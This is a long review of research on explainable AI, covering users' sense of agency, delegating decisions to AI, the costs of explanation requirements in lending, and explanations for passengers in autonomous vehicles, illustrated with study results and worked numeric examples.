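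| Trials | Average binding (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Confidence shown, least reliable system | −184 |
| Confidence shown, most reliable system | −121 |
| Confidence hidden, participant chose | −121 |
| Confidence hidden, system chose | −156 |

Vantrepotte and colleagues summarise their results as showing that the more explicable system increased participants' sense of agency, but displaying the system's confidence had no significant overall effect on binding. When participants could see the system's confidence, binding was strongest with the system that made the most mistakes. When they could not, binding was stronger if the system chose than if the participant did, the opposite of what we would expect from the autopilot experiment.

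Their explanation is that binding reflects effort. People work harder when they have a poor assistant, and the confidence figures help them see when they need to. This would account for the results with the unreliable system, but it would also make binding a doubtful measure of the feeling of control in this task. The experiment included no ratings of control that could settle the matter.

The results also complicate Pagliari and colleagues' theory that explanations make people more willing to accept a system by strengthening their sense of agency. The least reliable system produced the strongest binding, but participants rated its usefulness at 45 on average, compared with 67 for the most reliable one. Participants found the system more useful when it showed its confidence (59 against 54). When free to choose, they were also right more often with this information (82 percent against 79 percent),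 although the gain was significant only with the most reliable system. Information can therefore help people decide better without any clear increase in their sense of agency.

### Before the action or after it

"Turning right" announces an action and "90 percent sure" states confidence, but neither gives a reason. "I turned right because an aircraft was ahead" gives a reason, but if it comes after the turn, it can't help the operator anticipate that turn. It might help with the next turn, which is where Adenuga and Dodge expect explanations to be most useful.

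The evidence is strongest for announcements. It is mixed for showing confidence, because the 2022 experiment found an overall increase in the sense of agency but the follow-up did not. None of these experiments tested giving people reasons after the action, so they do not support the claim that a refusal letter makes an applicant feel more in control.

A system could also give its reasons before it acts. Pagliari and colleagues suggest that a system should disclose its goal as well as its next step. For example, an autopilot might tell the operator that it is about to turn right to avoid another aircraft. To find out whether the reason adds anything, researchers would have to compare this message with one that only announces the turn.

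### Feeling control without having it

According to a leading theory, people feel in control when the result of an action matches what they predicted. An announcement tells people what to expect, so what happens next matches their prediction even if they did nothing to cause it.

Didion and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues in which participants wore a smock and kept their arms at their sides while an experimenter behind them reached through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over the experimenter's arms, particularly when they heard instructions describing each movement in advance. The instructions strengthened the feeling of control but gave participants no way to move or stop the arms.

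In the dot experiment, too, the system showed its confidence on some trials in which participants had to follow its choice. Binding on these trials did not differ significantly from binding on trials in which the system showed its confidence but participants chose for themselves. If binding measures the sense of agency here, taking away people's choice did not noticeably weaken it.

A lender could take advantage of this. Suppose it tells the applicant with two late payments that its software will refuse the loan tomorrow because of those payments. The applicant would then expect the refusal and may feel more in control. But if the lender accepts no corrections before the decision, the applicant has no more influence than before. A button that reported the payments as someone else's and paused the decision would give the applicant real control, and knowing the reason for the refusal would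 help them decide when to press it.

Pagliari and colleagues acknowledge that such illusions raise ethical questions, which they would weigh against the benefit of keeping operators engaged. Nakashima and Kumada (2020), in *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation*, aim to find out how to maintain the sense of agency "(illusorily)" while a system is in control. The benefit of engagement is much easier to defend for an operator who has a working override and needs to stay alert than for a refused applicant, who has nothing to supervise.

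Direct evidence on the link between felt and actual control is still missing. Researchers would need to vary both the explanation and whether people can change the result, then measure how much control people feel and how often they correct a mistake. The dot experiment came closest, but participants pressed a key even when they had no choice, and the researchers measured the sense of agency only through binding. None of these experiments involved people affected by real decisions about loans, jobs or benefits.

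### Drivers who share control

Feeling in control may still matter for safety when a person has to take over from a machine. Wen and colleagues argue that drivers of partly automated cars who do not feel in control may rely on the system too much and react late. In a simulator study they cite, drivers felt less in control than when driving manually, even when the system steered only if the car strayed from the road. Another study found that drivers took longer to brake in an emergency when using cruise control.

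These findings do not show that restoring the feeling of control would make drivers react faster. Cruise control also leaves drivers less physically prepared to brake, which Wen and colleagues cite as a probable cause of the delay. In another study, reminders kept drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, but drivers still did not intervene to prevent a crash, although they had the means to do so.

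The sense of agency is also difficult to measure during a drive. Asking for ratings interrupts the driver, and measuring binding requires a delay between an action and its effect, which would be unnatural and disruptive in steering. The review suggests looking for indirect signs in drivers' gaze, steering or brain activity, but these also change for other reasons, such as road conditions.

### Handing decisions to AI

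Explanations can also lead people to give up control. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a paper in *Information Systems Research*, reports two experiments on whether explanations change experts' confidence in their own ability and their willingness to delegate. This confidence differs from the sense of agency, since an estate agent can feel fully in charge of a valuation and still doubt that it is right.

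In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents estimated the listing prices of four apartments. For each one, they could use their own estimate or irrevocably choose the AI's without seeing it. Choosing the AI's saved no time, because they had to estimate every price anyway. Before they began, one group saw charts of how features such as living space generally affected the AI's predictions, along with three examples with explanations. The other group saw examples without explanations.

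| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of own estimates expected to be accurate | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Share actually accurate | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Apartments handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error of final estimates | €335,426 | €183,929 |

An estimate counted as accurate if it was within 10 percent of the listing price. The difference in actual accuracy could be due to chance, so the agents had probably become more realistic about their ability rather than better at the task. Their beliefs about the AI's accuracy did not change significantly, although they trusted it somewhat more. Even with explanations, they estimated too many prices themselves, since the AI's average error would have been €113,524 if it had estimated them all.

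In the second experiment, 200 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers would repay 30 loans, and the researchers analysed data from 152 of them. Explanations raised the share of loans the workers handed over to the AI from 53.5 to 59.1 percent and the accuracy of the final predictions from 63.2 to 66.0 percent. Handing over another 5.6 percent of loans at random would have added less than one percentage point, because people in a preliminary test were right about 56 percent of the time and the AI just under 70 percent. The workers seem to have become better at choosing which loans to judge themselves.

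Confidence dropped mainly among workers who thought the AI's approach differed from their own. Those who saw a close match hardly changed their views. The researchers did not control how similar the approaches seemed, so some other difference between the two groups could be responsible.

Workers also lost some confidence where they had little reason to. On loans that people judged correctly about 80 percent of the time, average confidence was already too low at 69.8 percent, and it fell to 66.2 percent. On loans that people usually judged poorly, it fell from 67.5 to 61.0 percent. The researchers warn that experts may start handing over work they do well. A deployer could reduce this risk by showing staff their past accuracy on different types of cases, which participants in these experiments did not see until the end.

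## What explanation requirements cost

Explanations made the finance workers lose some confidence that their record justified. Deployers, applicants and software suppliers bear other costs. *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) lists seven: designing the explanations, losing accuracy, keeping records of decisions, exposing trade secrets, helping people game the system, creating precedents that limit later decisions, and reaching the market later. It does not measure them. Researchers have measured the loss of accuracy in many comparisons, and some have measured computing time. The arguments below about gaming, copying and leaks of personal data are based on how these costs would arise, not on figures.

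### Accuracy

Explanation requirements reduce accuracy only if deployers change the model. A lender that keeps its neural network and adds post-hoc explanations makes the same predictions as before. A lender that distrusts such explanations, or whose regulator rejects them, may switch to an interpretable model. If that model is less accurate, the lender loses money on unpaid loans and refuses some applicants who would have repaid.

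*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* notes that the CJEU has ruled out opaque machine learning for some uses that seriously affect people's rights. It warns that governments and companies could end up with weaker systems for detecting fraud and other crimes, but gives no figures.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her main claim is that complex models often do no better than simple ones on well-prepared structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as income and late payments. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, where algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, but the team improved its predictions significantly by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

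Rudin also discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. However, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that anyone could interpret it if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy brought no gain in accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about what a complex model can achieve.

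Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, accept part of this criticism but think Rudin generalises too far. She argues that many models usually predict a given outcome almost equally well, so at least one of them is probably simple. They reply that there may be few such models and all of them may be complex. Even if a simple one exists, a team may not find it in a reasonable time. In image recognition and language, researchers spent decades designing features by hand, and neural networks that learned their own features then did much better. Crook and colleagues take this as evidence that some patterns are too intricate for simple models.

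Their own account adds development time to the trade-off. With a fixed amount of time, a team may have to choose between performance and explainability, but with more time it may improve both. They also argue that if one team spends months refining a simple model, a fair comparison would give another team as many months to work out how an opaque model behaves. They offer no new measurements, but recent comparisons show large differences between tasks.

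In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten models could identify people who had had a heart attack, using answers from 442,067 people in an American health survey. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random person who has had a heart attack than to a random person who has not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. An explainable boosting machine, which adds up a readable curve for each factor and some pairs of factors, scored 0.843, and the best opaque model scored 0.844.

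The choice of survey questions mattered far more than whether the model was interpretable. Earlier studies had included questions about a heart disease diagnosis and a chest scan, both of which can result from a heart attack. Without these questions, every model's score fell by about 0.05, fifty times the gap between the interpretable model and the best opaque one.

The interpretable model also let the researchers see how sex affected its results. With a single threshold, it detected 75 percent of women's heart attacks and 89 percent of men's. The researchers cut the average gap from about 13 percentage points to 1 by editing the model's curves and adjusting its baseline for each sex. Separate thresholds for men and women worked equally well, and a deployer can also use them with an opaque model, so interpretability made the repair easier to inspect but no more effective.

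Opaque models have a larger advantage in lending. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records. The best were tabular foundation models, which learn general patterns from large collections of tables and apply them to a lender's data without further training. In a second experiment, on six of the datasets, the researchers made defaults increasingly rare. The table compares their results with those of the heart attack study. The only interpretable model in the table is logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs.

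| Task | Logistic regression (AUC) | Boosted trees (AUC) | Best foundation model (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past heart attacks | 0.841 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| Loans, 15% default | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| Loans, 0.25% default | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

At the 15 percent default rate, the foundation model would rank a defaulter as riskier than a good borrower in 783 of 1,000 random pairs, compared with 716 for logistic regression, a gap large enough to matter to lenders and applicants. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) summarises an older benchmark of 41 methods, which also found that models combining many predictors gained 0.03 to 0.05.

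A model with a high AUC can still produce unrealistic probabilities. The leading foundation model underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right overall. Lenders can correct this kind of bias in a separate step.

Logistic regression is also one of the simplest interpretable models, so comparing it with the best opaque model can exaggerate the performance lost to interpretability. *XNNTab* (2025), which proposes an interpretable neural network, reports scores on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.476 and opaque boosted trees scored 0.942. A decision tree scored 0.844 and the interpretable network 0.878, so both closed most of the gap. On another dataset, logistic regression came close, at 0.782 against 0.815.

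Other comparisons also found little or no loss of accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two studies. In the first, which covered 16 tasks in drug research, opaque models were more accurate, but by a limited amount. The second, on public policy, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated newer models that add up a curve for each factor. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, regard their results as strong evidence against the assumed trade-off.

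A lender therefore has to measure the loss in accuracy on its own data. Rudin suggests requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Her stronger proposal would bar deployers from using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one existed.

### Computing and delay

Interpretable models can be slow to build but quick to run. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce especially compact models took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". Training happens only occasionally, and it isn't always slow. Rudin reports that software found the three-rule alternative to COMPAS in under a minute.

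When making predictions, however, an interpretable model can be faster than a foundation model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues' interpretable model scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the most accurate foundation model took about 19 minutes (1,153.8 seconds) on a graphics processor.

Post-hoc explanations multiply that time because they run the model repeatedly. If the time grew in proportion to the number of artificial cases, SHAP at its default setting would need about 160 hours to explain every result from the foundation model. LIME, which uses ten times as many cases, would need about 67 days. If only one person in a hundred asked for an explanation, SHAP's total would fall to 1.6 hours. The interpretable model doesn't need this extra step because its calculation already includes each factor's contribution. The computing cost therefore falls mainly on deployers that use a slow opaque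 model and must explain every result.

At these speeds, a single SHAP explanation would take about 6.5 seconds. A loan applicant would not notice the delay, but a car that had to compute an explanation before braking could crash.

In *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, Nannini describes concerns that tailored explanations for every decision could become unmanageable for both computers and readers. One proposed compromise is to give everyone a general description of the system and add an individual explanation when a decision's risk exceeds a set level.

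### Staff time and records

Explanations take people's time to design and to read. Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models require considerable effort from analysts who understand both the statistics and the subject, and that many organisations have no such analysts. She argues that in high-stakes decisions their time still costs less than a flawed model. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, expect the engineering work to burden small companies most, because they have fewer people to do it. Beaudouin and colleagues add that a design for one use or country will rarely suit another, so a deployer may have to pay for several.

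In He and colleagues' experiment with ten loan applications, people who could question a GPT-4 assistant took 40 minutes longer than those who saw only the advice, or four extra minutes per application. At that rate, 100,000 applications would take an extra 6,700 hours, or about a year's work for four full-time employees. Trained staff would probably need less extra time, because participants had to learn the tool and the total included everything else they did in the study.

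Explaining decisions can also take time away from other people. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. Hospitals therefore ask for these explanations from newly qualified doctors, who are more likely to make mistakes and whose time is less valuable, but not from experienced ones.

Deployers also have to pay to store records of individual decisions, which Beaudouin and colleagues expect to be one of the largest costs of explaining those decisions. A doctor can often reconstruct the reasons for a diagnosis when a patient sues, but software keeps only what its designers chose to store. Storing these records also reduces applicants' privacy. Privacy law generally requires deployers to delete personal data as soon as they can, but a duty to explain gives them a reason to keep it.

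Past explanations can also limit a deployer's later decisions. If a lender tells one applicant that it ignored a late payment because of a hospital stay, the next applicant with the same history will expect the same treatment. Beaudouin and colleagues count this loss of flexibility as a cost, but it may benefit applicants by making the lender more consistent.

### Gaming

An applicant who knows a rule can satisfy it without changing what the rule is meant to measure. Suppose an applicant has an income of 24, no late payments and a debt of 10. The earlier loan formula gives a score of 12 − 0 − 3 = 9, so the lender refuses. If the lender explains that it would have approved the loan had there been no debt, the applicant could borrow 10 from a relative to pay off the debt, reapply with a score of 12, and pay the relative back afterwards. The applicant would then have the loan but be no more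 likely to repay it than before.

Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed. Improving one's credit score should mean becoming a better borrower, so disclosure would encourage the behaviour the lender wants. This argument works for factors that help people repay, such as a lasting rise in income, but less well for factors that merely correlate with repayment, because applicants can change them without becoming better borrowers.

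The reply is weakest for fraud detection. A bank that told customers which pattern of transfers triggered an investigation would help criminals avoid that pattern, and the bank would gain nothing from their change in behaviour. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* warns that a very detailed account of a system could help attackers. Lenders bear the first losses from gaming, but they may then raise the threshold for everyone, which would hurt applicants who reported their debts honestly.

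### Copying the model

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that explanations don't have to reveal trade secrets. For example, an examiner can test whether race affected a decision without looking inside the system. But the results of such tests provide information about the model, and a competitor could collect them.

Suppose a competitor knows that the lender adds up three weighted figures but does not know the weights. It obtains three counterfactual letters, which reveal three sets of figures that only just qualify:

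| Income | Late payments | Debt | What the competitor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 2 | 10 | 38a + 2b + 10c = T |
| 30 | 0 | 10 | 30a + 10c = T |
| 36 | 0 | 20 | 36a + 20c = T |

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the unknown weights and *T* is the threshold. Subtracting the second equation from the third gives 6a + 10c = 0, so c = −0.6a. The second equation then becomes 24a = T, and the first gives b = −4a. If the competitor sets T at 12, it gets weights of 0.5, −2 and −0.3, which is the lender's exact formula. Any other value of T would produce the same decisions.

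Copying a model with hundreds of inputs and no simple form would take far more letters, and a competitor might get only an approximation. The example shows that copying is possible, not that it is common or expensive for lenders. The company that paid to develop the model would bear the loss. Under the GDPR, it can ask an authority or court to weigh its interest in secrecy against the applicant's interests.

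Companies that sell predictions also have a financial reason to avoid interpretable models. Rudin notes that nobody could easily make money from three published rules that predict as well as COMPAS. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model and releasing it to the public, which would shift development costs to governments or charities. She concedes that applying interpretability requirements too broadly could discourage companies from useful work.

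### Personal data

Explanations can also expose people other than the applicant. Some methods justify a decision by showing similar cases. If a lender told a refused applicant that someone in the same village with an income of 31 and no late payments had been approved, the applicant might recognise a neighbour. Removing the village and rounding the figures would protect the neighbour better but make the comparison less useful. Repeatedly questioning a model carries a related risk, so Huang and Grote would limit it.

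A lender may also need to collect more data to explain its decisions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that software can infer characteristics nobody entered, such as age or sex, from shopping habits or medical records. To check for this, the lender has to know each person's true age or sex. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would let the lender collect that information only for testing, because an employee who could see it might use it in the final decision. The people whose data the lender collects bear this risk, and most of them will never ask for an explanation.

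### Evidence that the supplier holds

The deployer usually owes the explanation, but another company may hold the evidence. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot describe an AI-assisted decision as the product of a chain that can include a software supplier, a cloud service and the developer of the underlying model. Companies often record what they sent to an AI service and what came back, but they may not record the model version, its instructions, the documents it retrieved or the threshold that applied.

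The loan example shows how this can lead to a false explanation. Suppose a supplier runs the formula, and the lender keeps only the applicant's three figures and the refusal. In June the supplier changes the weight on late payments from −2 to −1. The refused applicant asks for an explanation in September, and the lender runs the application again. The score is now 15 − 2 − 3 = 10, still a refusal, and the software reports that an income of 34 would have been enough. The lender passes this on in good faith, but under the original formula an income of 34 would have scored 17 − 4 − 3 = 10, and the applicant would have needed 38.

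A lender could avoid this by requiring the supplier to keep old versions, log every change and answer questions about past decisions. The supplier would presumably charge for that work, and a small lender has little power to insist on it. Baesens and colleagues expect similar problems with foundation models for credit. Lenders may come to depend on an outside company that can change the model, its price or its terms of access, while still having the duty to explain. Jankov and Piernot describe the gap in general terms and do not measure how many deployers lack the records they would need.

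### Weighing benefits against costs

Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, conclude from these costs that the law should demand explanations selectively. They find that people generally expect an explanation when three conditions hold:

- The decision affects someone other than the person who made it.
- Knowing about an error would be useful, for instance because the victim could get compensation or the decision-maker could avoid repeating it.
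- There is some reason to suspect an error, such as an irrelevant input, a strange result or a decision-maker with something to gain.

The conditions for requiring an explanation are matters of degree, so weaker suspicion can be enough when the injury is serious. A manufacturer that had to make its toaster explain why the bread was ready might drop the feature. By contrast, society might accept a slightly less accurate loan system to be able to check that it does not discriminate. If an unexplained system makes fewer errors overall, the paper suggests that it might be allowed to operate while being monitored for whether its errors fall on protected groups. For now, the paper recommends that AI systems should explain themselves wherever the law would require a person to do so, but it acknowledges that there is "little data" on what this would cost.

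Requiring people to suspect something is wrong before they can get an explanation creates a problem for those who need the explanation to suspect anything. A credit applicant whose file contains someone else's late payments sees only an ordinary refusal. American credit law avoids the problem by entitling every refused applicant to reasons. Defenders of due process would also reject requiring an explanation to be useful, because they think people are owed reasons even when they cannot appeal.

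Beaudouin and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding how much explanation a system needs:

1. Describe the context: who will receive the explanation, what harm the system could do, what the law requires, and whether operators need explanations to do their work.
2. Identify the technical methods available.
3. Choose how much to explain about the whole system and about individual decisions, taking account of the costs.

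Explanation requirements would be light for a music recommendation service and much stricter for an autonomous vehicle's image recognition, because an explanation could help establish why the vehicle crashed. For the refused loan, the law requires reasons, and the formula makes them very easy to produce. The applicant has time to read them but probably has no statistical training, so the lender could reasonably send the applicant's three figures with a plain account of how each affected the score, and keep a record until the period for complaints has passed.

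The procedure includes the right questions but provides no common unit for the answers, so someone still has to decide how many hours of staff time a corrected refusal is worth. A lender that made this decision alone would have reason to explain too little, because it pays for the explanations while applicants suffer most from uncorrected refusals.

### A break-even calculation

The trade-off between accuracy and correction can be put into numbers. Suppose that a lender makes 100,000 decisions. An opaque model gets 5,000 of them wrong, and nobody corrects any. An explained model gets 6,000 wrong, but people use the explanations to get a share *r* of those errors corrected. The explained model leaves fewer errors standing if

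6,000 × (1 − r) < 5,000

which means that *r* must exceed one in six, or about 16.7 percent. At exactly that rate, people correct 1,000 errors and the two systems tie.

The calculation assumes that every error matters equally, that corrections arrive in time to help, and that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. It also assumes that no one can correct the opaque model's errors, although a borrower could spot a false record without knowing how the model works. Changing one assumption at a time raises the threshold:

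| Assumption | Share of errors that people must get corrected |
|---|---|
| As above | More than 16.7% |
| People also correct 10% of the opaque model's errors | More than 25% |
| Reviewers overturn 0.5% of the explained model's correct decisions | More than 24.5% |
| Half the explained model's errors are mistaken approvals, which nobody contests | More than 33.3% of wrongful refusals |

A correction rate of one in six may be hard to reach because each correction requires several steps. If 40 percent of the people with a wrong decision asked for an explanation, 60 percent of those found the mistake, and 70 percent of those won a review, the rate would be 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 16.8 percent, just over one in six. These percentages are invented, and a lender would need to track its own refusals and reviews to get real ones.

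The 1,000 extra errors are also an assumption. In the heart attack study, the interpretable model was almost as accurate as the best opaque one, and a lender that adds post-hoc explanations to its existing model loses no accuracy. If both systems made 5,000 errors, a single correction would leave the explained system with fewer errors, and the lender would only have to decide whether the corrections were worth the money.

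Suppose instead that the explained model makes 6,000 errors, people get 1,500 of them corrected, and the explanations cost 2 euros per decision. The lender spends 200,000 euros and has 4,500 errors instead of 5,000, which is 400 euros for each error avoided. That would be a low price for preventing the wrongful refusal of a family's mortgage, but a high one for preventing the wrongful refusal of a 10-euro phone contract.

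## Explanations for passengers in autonomous vehicles

The lender's break-even calculation depended on corrections arriving in time to help. In a moving car, there may be only a second or two to make one.

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes passengers, who have no driving duties, from auxiliary drivers, who can take part in the driving. Whether a person is a passenger or an auxiliary driver depends on how much the vehicle does by itself. Engineers rank vehicles from Level 0, which have no automation, to Level 5, which can drive themselves anywhere. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road and correct the car. At Level 3, the driver can look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle, such as a driverless taxi, does all the driving within a set area or under set conditions.

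An explanation lets a driver do more than a passenger who has no controls. A driver who hears "obstacle ahead" can brake harder, steer around the obstacle, or see that the road is empty and override the car. Drivers are therefore supervising users who have seconds to decide. A passenger without controls can brace, but can change what the vehicle does only if it accepts requests, for example to stop or take another road. Otherwise the explanation is useful mainly afterwards, when the passenger decides whether to complain or ride again.

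### What the car is doing and why

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator to test messages about automatic braking. The students steered and controlled their speed, but the car braked automatically to prevent collisions, for instance when a pedestrian ran into the road. One group heard no message. The other three heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), or both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead").

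Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard why. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering, which was still their job. The message also gave them no idea what to look out for.

Drivers felt best when they heard only why the car was acting, and worst when they also heard what it was doing, although the group that heard both drove most safely. Koo and colleagues think the longer message was too much to take in during an emergency, but they did not measure mental workload. If they are right, a manufacturer that chose the message customers liked best would not choose the safest one.

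The safety result needs confirmation. Each group had only 16 people, and the researchers compared six measures of safe driving, including collisions and missed stop signs. Only the road-edge measure differed significantly, and testing six measures makes it more likely that one will differ by chance. According to the paper's abstract, hearing reasons also improved driving, but drivers who heard the reason alone did no better than those who heard nothing. Passengers don't drive, so only the findings about feelings could apply to them.

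### Before or after the action

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, studied people with no driving to do. Their 32 participants sat in a stationary car surrounded by screens, which simulated a Level 4 vehicle. Each took four drives of six to eight minutes, and each drive included three unexpected events, such as a change of route or an approaching police car. The drives differed in how the car communicated:

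- It gave no explanation.
- It explained each action seven seconds beforehand, as in "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
- It explained each action within one second afterwards.
- It explained what it planned to do and, seven seconds later, asked for permission.

Participants gave the car the highest trust ratings when it explained its actions before taking them. Explanations given afterward did not have this effect, and the average trust rating across the two kinds of explanation was no higher than when the car gave none. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between any of the drives.

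Timing may not account for the whole difference in trust, because the events differed between drives and some may have been more alarming than others. In the drive with advance explanations, the car slowed for an oversized vehicle, while in the silent drive another vehicle swerved in front of the car.

Four earlier studies summarised by Du and colleagues fit the same pattern. In three of them, explaining the car's actions in advance increased trust or acceptance. Drivers in one of the three also felt more in control, as operators did when the aircraft system announced its next step. In the fourth, by Körber and colleagues (2018), the car explained only after asking the driver to take over. Trust did not rise significantly, but participants felt they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers better.

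Seven seconds' notice is also impossible in an emergency. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 97 metres in that time. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the car would reach them in 1.8 seconds, so it must brake before it could finish explaining why. Advance explanations suit planned actions, such as a detour or a lane change.

### When people want an explanation

Emergencies are also when people seem to want explanations most. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed 18 people 38 short driving clips without explanations. Participants imagined being passengers in a self-driving car and rated from 1 to 10 how necessary an explanation would be.

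The average rating of the need for an explanation ranged from 2.27 to 8.22 across clips. Near-crashes had the strongest correlation with this need, at 0.18, compared with 0.12 for merging or changing lanes and 0.01 for stop signs. Even 0.18 is weak, since near-crashes accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in ratings.

People differed far more than these averages suggest. The ratings for a single clip had an average standard deviation of 2.97, so if a clip averaged 5, ratings of 2 and 8 would both be common. Participants disagreed most about a clip of a car gradually speeding up and least about one with a sudden stop. Those classed as aggressive drivers gave ratings 18 percent lower than those classed as cautious. A single rule for when to explain would therefore annoy some passengers and leave others uninformed.

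Shen and colleagues also published a dataset of 1,103 clips, each scored for how much it needs an explanation. Five student annotators, not the 18 participants, gave the scores. The clips came from a collection of braking events, so they contain more incidents than an ordinary journey. The researchers used the clips to train a model to predict when a passenger needs an explanation. It achieved an AUC of 0.63 to 0.68, not far above the 0.54 to 0.58 they report for guessing. The model performed worst at identifying moments of moderate need, where people disagree most.

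Many people expect explanations to increase their trust. In *What's Happening*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025) surveyed 30 people who had ridden in autonomous vehicles or read widely about them, and 27 said they would trust a car more if it explained its actions. Seventeen wanted to choose how they received the information. One participant with a hearing impairment, for example, asked for visual alerts. The answers about trust are predictions about a general idea, but participants in Du and colleagues' experiment did not trust the car more when its explanations came too late.

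Luo and colleagues built a system that combines a map, a view from above, text and a voice. The voice is silent during steady driving, says what the car is doing when it turns, and adds a reason when it brakes suddenly. They report that the system raised trust by more than 8 percent on average and by more than 30 percent in ordinary conditions. Since the voice says least in ordinary conditions, much of the gain there may have come from the display.

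### Speaking, waiting and staying silent

A spoken message can interrupt a passenger who is doing something else. In *When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), 41 people rode in a virtual-reality simulation of a fully automated car while they watched the road, watched a video on a phone, or did a counting task on a phone with regular breaks. Each participant experienced two systems. One announced every event immediately. The other, a selective system, could speak immediately, wait 20 seconds or stay silent. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, first for the system that always spoke and then for the selective one.

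| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective system | Felt interrupted | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Counting task | Spoke immediately | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Counting task | Waited | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
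| Blocked drop-off point | Video | Waited | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Slight slowdown | Video | Silent | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |

Waiting worked best, because passengers felt less interrupted and found the message about as useful. Silence also reduced interruption, but passengers found it much less useful than a message, even when they could see the pedestrian for themselves.

A message from the car tells passengers that it has detected something. One participant said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Passengers' pupils widened more when the car stayed silent about a pedestrian and roadworks than when it spoke. Wider pupils can be a sign of greater effort or arousal, so silence may leave passengers with more to work out.

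Average trust was almost identical for the two systems, at 4.95 and 4.96, but people who already trusted autonomous vehicles tended to prefer the selective system, while those with little trust tended to prefer one that always spoke. Earlier trust correlated at 0.79 with finding the selective system's choices more appropriate. A car could let passengers choose how often it speaks, which would also address some of the disagreement that Shen and colleagues found.

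For the emergency vehicle, both systems gave the same message at the same time, yet participants found the selective one slightly more interrupting, perhaps because it had been quiet elsewhere. Differences of about half a point may therefore reflect the contrast between the systems, although waiting or staying silent reduced interruption by much more. The researchers decided in advance what the selective system would do at each event, whereas a real car would have to detect what its passenger was doing and estimate how long the message could wait.

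### Passengers who cannot see the road

Sighted passengers can often see why the car has stopped, but blind passengers depend on what it tells them. Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, tested how much spoken and other audio information to provide. They showed 35 people, 12 of them with visual impairments, three online videos of the same six-minute ride.

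At the low information level, participants heard only safety-related sounds, such as those marking the start and end of the ride. The medium level added information about the car's actions and updates on the route, including a detour that would delay arrival by one minute. The high level added information about sights along the way and the surroundings at the destination.

Across both groups combined, average trust rose from 3.10 out of 5 with low information to 3.97 with medium information, and was 3.94 with high information. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how trust changed, but with only 12 visually impaired participants they could easily have missed one. Needs also varied among those 12, since some were blind and others had useful remaining sight.

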